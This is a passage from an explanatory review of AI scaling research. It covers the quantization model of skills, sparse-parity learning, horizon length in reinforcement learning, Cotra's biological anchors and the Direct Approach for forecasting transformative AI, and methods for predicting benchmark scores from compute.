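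When α = 1, the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k². A network that has learned the 10 most common skills lacks the skill it needs in 5.8% of examples, and one that has learned the top 20 lacks it in 3.0%. Doubling the number of skills roughly halves the loss. This takes twice the parameters but four times the data, because the 20th skill is a quarter as common as the 10th.

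The model also estimates that learning a single skill takes about τ/p tokens of training text. If a skill helped with one token in a million (p) and took 1,000 relevant examples to learn (τ), the text would have to contain about a billion tokens. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast new capabilities this way by estimating how often each would help with the training text. Unlike fitting a curve, this would not require having seen the skill in a smaller model. However, the forecast also requires τ, which cannot be derived from the model.

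"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits is odd or even, with a different set of positions for each puzzle. Extra digits at the start of the input indicate which puzzle to solve, and the puzzles' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly, which shows that a smooth scaling law can be the average of many sudden gains.

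The exponents fitted less well. The number of steps needed to learn a puzzle grew as p^(−0.81) instead of 1/p, so the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model usually predicts the exponent for model size accurately but underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn the nth skill grows only in proportion to n under some common optimizers. The two exponents are then equal, which seems closer to published results, although the paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

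Michaud and colleagues studied real text using Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data. The loss of the six smallest models fell with size with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequency of the kth most common skill should be proportional to k^(−1.083). To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens whose loss would respond similarly to a change in the model's parameters. Many groups were coherent, including one of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which they considered compatible with the prediction because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2. On the artificial puzzles, where the true exponent is 1.4, the method gave about 1.1.

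That margin is too wide for predicting requirements. The scaling exponent is the slope minus 1, so the measured slope gives 0.24 instead of 0.083. Halving the reducible loss would take about 18 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.24, and about 4,200 times as many with 0.083.

The model also implies that the data exponent in a scaling law should equal α/(α+1), where α is the exponent for model size. Michaud and colleagues found the published measurements too messy to settle whether this holds, but noted that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to this rule than to equality. The corrected Chinchilla fit is closer to equality. Its exponent is 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data, while the rule predicts 0.258 for data. The dimension theory suggests that the two exponents should be nearly equal, so this one fit now mildly supports it.

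The starting assumptions are also open to doubt. For most tokens in real text, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The theory can explain this if several skills contribute to each prediction, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a continuous process might be the simpler explanation. They also treat skills as independent, although some presumably build on others, and they ignore that larger networks learn more from the same data.

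### Solutions that are short but hard to find

All 500 puzzles in that experiment were equally hard, so frequency alone determined when a network learned each one. Tasks can also differ in how much searching they take. The puzzles are instances of the sparse parity problem, a standard example of a task that requires search. The learner is given strings of n random binary digits, each labeled odd or even, and must find the k positions that determine the label. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) examines how neural networks solve this problem.

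One example is learning to predict whether the digits at three unknown positions in a random string of 30 binary digits have an odd or even sum. There are 4,060 possible sets of three positions. Each labeled string rules out about half of the remaining sets, so about a dozen strings contain enough information to identify the right one. Finding it is much harder, because a nearly correct guess predicts the label no better than chance. If the label depends on positions 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4, its answer is right exactly when the digits at positions 3 and 4 agree, which happens half the time. The learner therefore has no sign that two of its positions are correct.

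With k = 4 there are 27,405 sets. The information needed rises only from about 12 strings to about 15, but the amount of searching rises much more. For methods that learn from noisy averages over examples, as gradient-based training does, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to n^k. Each additional relevant position therefore multiplies this minimum by about n, here from 27,000 to 810,000. Part of this difficulty comes from the method, because ordinary algebra on the equations solves the puzzle quickly if the labels contain no errors. If even a few labels are wrong, researchers believe that every method needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n, and that the power rises with k.

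Barak and colleagues tried 15 network configurations on strings of 10, 20 and 30 digits with two, three or four relevant positions. At a suitable learning rate, each configuration solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew as a power of the string length, n, and that power was roughly proportional to the number of relevant positions, k, as the theory predicts. The formula n^k describes this growth but doesn't give the actual number of steps. In the hardest case, n^k is 810,000, but the networks needed far fewer steps. The power rose on longer strings, so extrapolating from the small puzzles would have underestimated the training required.

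In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero. During the plateau, the weights attached to the relevant positions grew steadily but did not yet affect the error. The networks were not guessing at random, because some random searches would have finished unusually early, and none of a million runs did. Barak and colleagues proved that an idealized network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%. Someone who saw only the error could not predict that the network would succeed or how much more compute it would need. Wider networks helped only up to a point, because the weights grow over successive training steps, which extra parameters cannot replace.

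It is still unclear how much of this difficulty occurs in useful tasks. Barak and colleagues leave to future work whether language or programming contains similar searches. If they do, a common skill with many interdependent parts could take longer to learn than a rare but simple one, and frequency alone would not predict the order in which a model learns skills.

### Horizon length and noisy feedback

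A language model gets feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning a model may take many actions before it learns whether they were good. A task's horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse at the task. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback comes in under a second, with running a company, where it can take months or years. The two horizons differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

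The simplest hypothesis is that the compute needed to train a model with N parameters is proportional to the horizon length times a power of N, with the same power for every task. Some forecasts of human-level systems make this assumption, which can change their results by many orders of magnitude.

The argument for it rests on noise. A common kind of reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow it are higher than expected. If the algorithm counts rewards over the next h steps, it credits each action with the results of many others, and from the point of view of that one action those results are noise. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked out the amount for a simple case in which every step is independent of the ones before it. The variance of the added noise is

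(h + 1/h − 2)/4

times the variance of a single reward. It is zero for a horizon of 1, 3.5 for a horizon of 16 and 63.5 for a horizon of 256, so at long horizons it grows almost in proportion to h. A training step based on c times as noisy a signal needs c times as many examples to be equally accurate.

The training signal is somewhat noisy even at a horizon of 1, because the examples vary. Longer horizons add to this noise rather than multiply it, so the number of samples needed to reach a given level of performance should have the form A + B·h, where A is fixed and B·h is proportional to the horizon h.

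### A test with games and handwritten digits

To test this, Hilton and colleagues needed a measure of performance other than game score, which rises too unevenly for scaling laws. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore defined a model's intrinsic performance as the training requirement for its score, meaning the least compute that would train a model of any size in the same family to that score. If a model took 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach 15 points and the best-sized model would take 4 × 10¹⁶, both have an intrinsic performance of 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at that score.

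They trained models on three small video games in easy and hard versions, on a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on labeling handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. After an initial period, intrinsic performance I followed a law much like the one for language models,

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where E is the number of interactions with the environment and the other symbols are fitted constants. The best model size grew as a power of compute, with exponents of about 0.40 to 0.65 for the video games, 0.66 to 0.80 for the digits and 0.76 for Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues do not trust the exact values, partly because they measured many compute budgets along the same runs, and they leave open whether careful tuning would bring all the exponents close to one half.

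The constant factors differed far more than the exponents, which were similar. For compute-efficient training, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as many interactions on Dota 2 as on digit labeling. An earlier study of generative models had found a factor of about 20 between small images and text. A difference in horizon could explain the larger gap, but Dota 2 and digit labeling differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of horizon.

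The experiment with digits was cleaner because the model received a reward immediately for each correct label, so looking ahead was useless. The researchers made the algorithm credit each answer with later rewards anyway and varied the horizon from 1 to 256. The number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon. The fit was worse for large models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of interactions fell slightly as the horizon grew, which the researchers suspect was a tuning problem.

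An invented example shows how much the fixed part matters. Suppose a task needs 2 million interactions plus 10,000 for each step of horizon. Someone who measures the requirement at a horizon of 10 and assumes that it is proportional to horizon will go badly wrong at longer ones:

| Horizon (steps) | Interactions needed | Forecast assuming proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
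| 100 | 3 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 12 million | 210 million |
| 10,000 | 102 million | 2.1 billion |

For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to the number of interactions, so the last forecast is about 20 times too high. A forecast can also be too low. The requirement rises by less than half between horizons of 10 and 100 but 8.5-fold between 1,000 and 10,000, so a forecaster who looked only at the shorter horizons could conclude that horizon hardly matters. To avoid this, a forecaster would need to know the horizon at which the fixed part of the requirement equals the part that grows with horizon, which is 200 here but may differ for other tasks. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part is small enough to ignore in any realistic task.

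Later work sometimes cites Hilton and colleagues' result with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), which trains language-model agents on episodes matched to their current ability, says that horizon changes the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. But in the digit experiments, the exponent for the best model size fell from 0.80 at a horizon of 1 to 0.66 at 256. Hilton and colleagues attribute the drop to not training the larger models for long enough, which is plausible but not demonstrated.

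Intrinsic performance cannot forecast the compute needed for a score that no model has reached, because it converts scores into compute using completed runs. Such a forecast requires a score that changes smoothly with compute. Hilton and colleagues found one for CoinRun, in which the player either collects a coin or fails. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of compute, and halving it took roughly four to six times as much compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes this and other early studies for not checking their fitted laws against new runs. It replaces the average score with a rating adapted from the Elo system used in chess, and finds that the rating extrapolates well where the average score does not. It also argues that not every environment has a scaling law, so small runs may be unable to predict the requirements of some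 tasks.

### Sparse rewards and learning long tasks through short ones

The digit experiment rewarded the model for every correct answer, but in a long task, such as running a project, the only feedback may be a single result at the end. This is one of the main difficulties of long tasks. Suppose a task consists of 10 choices between two options and gives a reward only if all 10 are right. An untrained model choosing at random succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. With 20 choices it succeeds about once in a million. It has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds, and the number of attempts that takes grows exponentially with the task's length, much faster than the noise argument implies. As in the parity puzzle, the difficulty is that a partly correct answer earns no credit. Hilton and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover sparse rewards or the need for exploration, and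 that sparse rewards could change the exponents as well as the constant factors.

Other considerations reduce the amount of training needed. People seldom learn a long task only by doing all of it and waiting for the result. Epoch points out that someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback in far less time than months or years. Developers can similarly train a model on progressively harder tasks, known as a curriculum, or train it first on a different task with quick feedback. Pre-training on text is the leading example, because it has a horizon of one token but teaches a model much of what it needs for longer tasks.

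In the parity puzzle, adding one label to each example would reduce the number of candidates a learner has to search from 4,060 to 463. The label would show whether the digits at the first two of the three hidden positions add up to an odd or even number, so the learner could search the 435 possible pairs and then the 28 remaining positions.

Comparing networks with human players gives a rough idea of how much earlier learning reduces the training a task requires. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated their StarPilot results to an infinitely wide network and estimated that it would need 18 million interactions to match the score a person reaches after a few games. That is about 10,000 times as many interactions as the person needs. For Dota 2, they estimated a factor of 100 to 1,000. Their networks started untrained, while people already know how to recognize objects and anticipate movement.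 The researchers expect the gap to be smaller for networks with suitable pre-training, but did not test this.

Epoch suggests dividing training into phases, each with its own horizon. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10¹³ tokens of text and then on a million attempts at a task that takes 10,000 tokens. The second phase uses 10¹⁰ tokens, a thousandth as many as the first. Multiplying all of pre-training by a horizon of 10,000 would instead give 10¹⁷ tokens. The phased estimate assumes that a million attempts are enough. Whether they are depends on how much the model learned from the text, which no formula yet predicts.

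Epoch tentatively concludes that horizon length cannot in practice provide good estimates of the compute needed for long tasks. Measuring it requires careful experiments of a kind that leading laboratories have got wrong, and estimating it from the nature of a task will probably give too high a figure. The researcher behind the review still thought it more likely than not that the amount of data should grow in proportion to model size. The difficulty is in estimating the factor for horizon length. Because developers have often turned long tasks into short ones, he leaned towards giving shorter horizons more weight.

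## Estimates for tasks that no model has yet done

A scaling law gives the amount of training needed to reach a target loss, but nobody knows which loss to aim for on a task that no model has done. One approach is to treat the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough. Another is to work out how low a model's loss must be before people can no longer tell its output from a human's. Forecasters have used both approaches mainly to estimate how much training AI would need to do most human work.

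### The brain as a yardstick

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose wide use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and assumed the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Four of her six estimates use the formula

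training compute = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the FLOP that the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model needs to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, a subjective second covers three or four words. H is the task's horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of horizon-long samples the model must learn from. Cotra set K to 1,700 and α to 0.8, based on how data needs had grown with model size in existing systems.

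With her central values and a medium horizon, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate of its computation is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allows the model ten times as much, because 2020 architectures were probably less efficient than the brain, so F is 10¹⁶.
2. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, and a model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 passes per second. This puts P anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra centers it on 3 × 10¹⁴.
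3. The number of samples is 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or 6.5 × 10¹⁴. That is about two per parameter.
4. The middle of the medium range for H is 32,000 seconds, or 8.8 hours. Training therefore takes 2.1 × 10¹⁹ subjective seconds, about 650 billion years of experience.
5. Multiplying by F gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's published median for this case is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because she drew the inputs from wide probability distributions instead of multiplying their central values. Even the lower figure is about 100 billion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

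She calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. Her case for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn. OpenAI's Dota 2 system needed about 7,000 years of play, while professional players of such games train for a few years. A transformative model would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, so developers might have to train it specifically to be a good learner. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over whole generations of animals. By analogy, it could take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

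Real training would mix short samples with long ones, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, a share q of the samples lasts one second, the same share of the remainder lasts ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, the average is 4.4 years, and training needs about 150,000 times as much compute.

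### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the range of horizons into three and added three other estimates, then gave each a probability of being roughly right.

| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
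| Genome | Brain-scale computation, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

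The lifetime anchor starts with a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because models already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over about 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10,000 FLOP per second. This gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Training might need much less, since population sizes did not evolve to save computation. But the estimate leaves out the computation that a developer repeating evolution would need to simulate the animals' environment.

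The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes, which then built large brains, so a model might need only 750 million parameters even if it performs as much computation as a brain. Cotra doubted this because it implied too low a cost for a smaller task, learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, her formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. If the number of parameters in a mouse's genome determined the cost, it would be roughly a hundredth of that, and she thought somebody would already have succeeded at that price.

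She applied similar reasoning to all six anchors. If a transformative model had been affordable in 2020, some company would probably have trained one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used for DeepMind's StarCraft system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

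Cotra says that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She regards the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and gives an 80% chance that the amount of compute it estimates, or less, would be enough. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because human feedback, and breaking long tasks into short steps, could plausibly shorten the horizon by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

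Cotra's value of 0.8 for α, the exponent relating training data to model size, was out of date within two years. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in proportion to model size, which makes α 1. For a model 100,000 times as large as those available at the time, this raises the requirement tenfold, since 100,000^0.2 is 10. The same finding reduced the compute needed to reach any given loss, but it raises Cotra's estimate because she had already based the model's size on the brain, so the finding could only add data.

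### Telling a model's text from a person's

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that forecasts based on biology are hard to test, since they typically predict when human-level AI will arrive but nothing before it. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from the loss itself. If p is the probability of each token in human writing and q is the probability the model gives it, the model's average loss splits into two parts:

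loss = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The term E in the Chinchilla formula estimates H(p), the entropy of the text. The reducible loss estimates D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over human text.

The divergence also measures how much evidence each token gives about who wrote the text. Suppose human writers follow a certain phrase with "however" 25% of the time, and a model does so 20% of the time. A judge who knows both figures and sees "however" after that phrase should multiply the odds that a human wrote the text by 1.25. Other words will lower the odds. On human text, the logarithm of the odds rises by D(p‖q) per token on average.

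At a reducible loss of 0.15 nats per token (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm), each token multiplies the odds by about 1.16. A judge who starts with even odds needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to reach odds of 100 to 1. Since 4.6/0.15 is about 31, this takes about 31 tokens, or roughly 22 words. The corrected Chinchilla law gives a reducible loss close to 0.15 at Gopher's compute budget, so an ideal judge could have recognized text from the best models of 2022 within a sentence or two. (If the model wrote the text, the evidence accumulates at the rate D(q‖p), which is nearly the same when the two distributions are close.)

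No person judges this well, because people don't know the probabilities and overlook most of the small differences between the two kinds of text. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, which divides the evidence a judge takes from each token. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 1,600 tokens instead of 31. The 53 is the median of a distribution that Epoch AI based on a poll of its own staff. The 15th percentile was about 10 and the 85th was 290.

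The next step is to decide how long a model must go undetected. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster could tell from another grandmaster only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. For scientific research, Epoch AI used the length of a typical paper as a guide and estimated it at 5,600 tokens. If a model can write whole papers that experts cannot tell from real ones, it can presumably do much of the work behind them.

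### From text length to compute

A longer text gives the judge more evidence, so the loss must be lower. If the judge has a slowdown of 53 and the text is 5,600 tokens long, the reducible loss must be at most 53 × 4.6/5,600, or 0.044 nats per token. The corrected Chinchilla constants then give the compute required. The slowdown factor makes an enormous difference:

| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
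|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| 53 | 0.044 | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 290 | 0.24 | 6 × 10²² |

The last figure is less than the compute used to train GPT-3, which could not write convincing scientific papers. Either experts are better judges of such papers than was assumed, or a scaling law fitted to general text underestimates the compute needed to write them.

The estimate depends just as much on length, because doubling the length halves the permitted loss, which takes about 49 times as much compute. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the necessary length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the compute required at the top of this range is more than 10¹¹ times that required at the bottom.

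Uncertainty about the loss floor, E, adds to this because the target is close to the floor. E has a standard error of 0.03, which is most of the 0.044 of loss above the floor that the example allows. If the true entropy of the text is 0.03 higher than the fitted floor, the same loss curve reaches the target at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the entropy is 0.03 lower, it takes 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 13,000 times as much. Refitting the other constants along with E would probably reduce this difference but not eliminate it. Barnett and Besiroglu, working before the correction, used the original constants, which give 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for this example, about 30 times the corrected figure.

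### Why imitation gives an upper bound

A model that perfectly imitates a competent person will be competent, but a model can also be competent without resembling a person. A program can beat every human at Go with moves that no human would play. Low loss also requires a model to reproduce writers' habits of phrasing and spelling, which have little to do with the quality of their work. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their figure as an upper bound, accepting that the true requirement is lower if imitation is an inefficient way to learn a skill.

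Epoch AI expects the bound to be at most a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models that predict the next token remain the dominant approach. To allow for this, its forecasting model moves the estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, reducing their distance in orders of magnitude by two-sevenths, a fraction that is a guess. For example, an estimate of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰ FLOP.

The bound is also less secure for human judges than for ideal ones. A model must match human writing in nearly every respect to deceive an ideal judge over a long text, but it can deceive a person if that person misses its mistakes. A large slowdown factor therefore lowers the estimated requirement but also weakens the guarantee of competence. The argument also depends on the loss law holding far beyond the runs used to fit it.

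Experiments could reduce some of these uncertainties. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing the volunteers' results with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor. They also suggest calculating the bound for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where the compute that programs actually needed is known. They had run neither test of the Direct Approach when they published.

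### Is the brain relevant at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected Cotra's method. He argued that researchers who don't know how to build a general intelligence can't get a meaningful number by averaging guesses about what it might resemble. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant.

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that most of this criticism concerns assumptions that the report doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when such AI might arrive. This defense works best for the high anchors, because if a training run as large as all of evolution would probably be enough, new methods can only lower the requirement.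 The defense does little to support the medium anchor, which is given the most weight and most resembles a point estimate.

According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, such rough estimates work when the errors in their inputs partly cancel. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. This fails if an input is unrelated to the quantity being estimated. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, because more than 90% of its computation took place in nematodes, which had no bearing on how human intelligence evolved. Averaging several anchors doesn't solve the problem if the process that produced them is unsound.

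### How the 2020 forecast has fared

Cotra turned her requirements into dates by estimating how quickly compute would become affordable and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. According to Epoch AI's summary, this gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra's report with foreseeing that progress would come largely from more compute, and with coming close on spending and hardware prices. He thinks her estimate of algorithmic progress was the furthest off. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch later estimated 200% a year, or a factor of 3. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, assumed progress would be slower than the study found,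 and acknowledged that she had researched this input least.

Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold each year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 700, of which the error in algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of about 150. In a simple extrapolation from GPT-3 in 2020, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP after about 20 years at the slower rate and 11 years at the faster one. In 2025, John Crox made a fuller calculation by using Epoch's growth rates in Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model, and got 2030.

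Alexander adds that the choice of anchors hardly affected the date, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same forecast. He also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because METR, an organization that tests AI models, finds that models can already complete tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes the feedback needed in training. A model trained mostly on short horizons may still complete long tasks, and if so, METR's results support short horizons.

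*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that the main error was in estimating algorithmic progress. It argues that Cotra got the hardest part, the compute requirement, seriously wrong, and that she missed the gains from letting models compute for longer when answering. It estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain much of the error in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

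Measurements made since 2020 are good evidence that the growth rate was wrong. Davidson's requirement is harder to judge. Crox's date of 2030 assumes that the requirement is about right, and so far the date can be compared only with other people's forecasts. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, a requirement a thousand times higher or lower would move the date by only about three years, so even the arrival of transformative AI near 2030 would be weak evidence of which anchor was correct.

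## From loss to scores on particular tasks

People who plan a model usually want to know how well it will do on a particular test (a "downstream task"), such as a science exam or a set of programming problems. A loss law can't predict this by itself, because the same drop in loss may raise one score by ten points and leave another unchanged. A forecaster also needs a formula that relates loss to score, or else one that predicts score directly from compute.

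### Fitting in two stages

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, calculate a separate loss for each test, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. In the first stage, they fit the Chinchilla formula to this loss, with separate constants for each test.

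The second stage converts this loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

The curve is flat at both ends because a weak model can only guess and no model can score above 100%. For MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each, the rounded formulas are

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

score = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))).

To find the requirement for a score of 55%, one works backwards:

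1. The second formula gives a score of 55% when L is 0.711.
2. Subtracting the floor of 0.45 leaves 0.261. At the compute-optimal split, 0.133 of this comes from model size and 0.128 from data.
3. Solving the two terms gives 48 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The same steps give 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for a score of 50% and 2.7 × 10²⁴ for 60%, so reaching 60% takes about 50 times as much compute as reaching 50%. These figures only illustrate the method, since rounding the constants shifts the predicted score by two or three points.

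Bhagia and colleagues fitted their formulas to a "ladder" of 16 small models. These came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The researchers wanted to predict the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models together.

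| Test | Questions | Error for 7B model (points) | Error for 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points, but it varied widely between tests. Part of this variation is predictable, because the second stage did worse on tests where the loss of the largest ladder model fluctuated more near the end of its training (a correlation of 0.82). The researchers had left two noisy tests out of the main set, so the average somewhat understates the error. When they cut the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the 7B model's, the error on MMLU grew from 1.3% of the score to about 12%.

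Meta had used the same two stages earlier in 2024 to forecast how its Llama 3 model would score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. According to Bhagia and colleagues, previous forecasts of this kind used at least 5% of the target model's compute.

### Fitting the score directly to compute

In 2023, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming ability from smaller models' scores, without using loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The average followed a smooth trend, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

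Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, propose a similar law for many kinds of test:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, for example, a raw score of 55% becomes 40%. Halving −ln Q takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. If α were 0.2, that would be 32 times as much, and three successive increases of that size would raise Q from 50% to 71%, then 84%, then 92%.

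They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all with 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger on 12 tests. The average error was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, while two-stage fits to the same runs were off by 4.4 to 4.7. The researchers think the second stage amplifies errors from the first.

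Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, that a one-stage fit was less robust. But their one-stage formula had seven constants to estimate from 16 finished runs, whereas the direct law has two. They also extrapolated much further, to a 13B target that used about 200 times as much compute as the ladder's largest small run. The direct law's advantage is therefore well supported for short extrapolations with a fixed recipe, but nobody has shown that it holds when compute grows by a factor of 200.

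A law in compute alone also gives the same prediction for a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time, if both used the same compute. Krajewski and colleagues therefore replace A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β, and the new form predicted held-out runs to within 1.8 points on average.

Both versions assume that a perfect score is possible, which mislabeled questions may prevent. They also work only once models do clearly better than chance. When the team trained models on general web text alone, using up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, scores on code and mathematics tests stayed at chance, so those runs could not be used to estimate how much training the tests require.

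### Why a smooth gain can look sudden

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer earns credit, the score is p^10. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln p:

| Compute | One step right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
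| 10,000 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 78% |

On a test of 200 such tasks, the smallest model would probably solve none and the next about four, while the third would solve 27. The third model's success at each step had improved no faster than before, but someone who saw only these scores might conclude that it had acquired a new ability.

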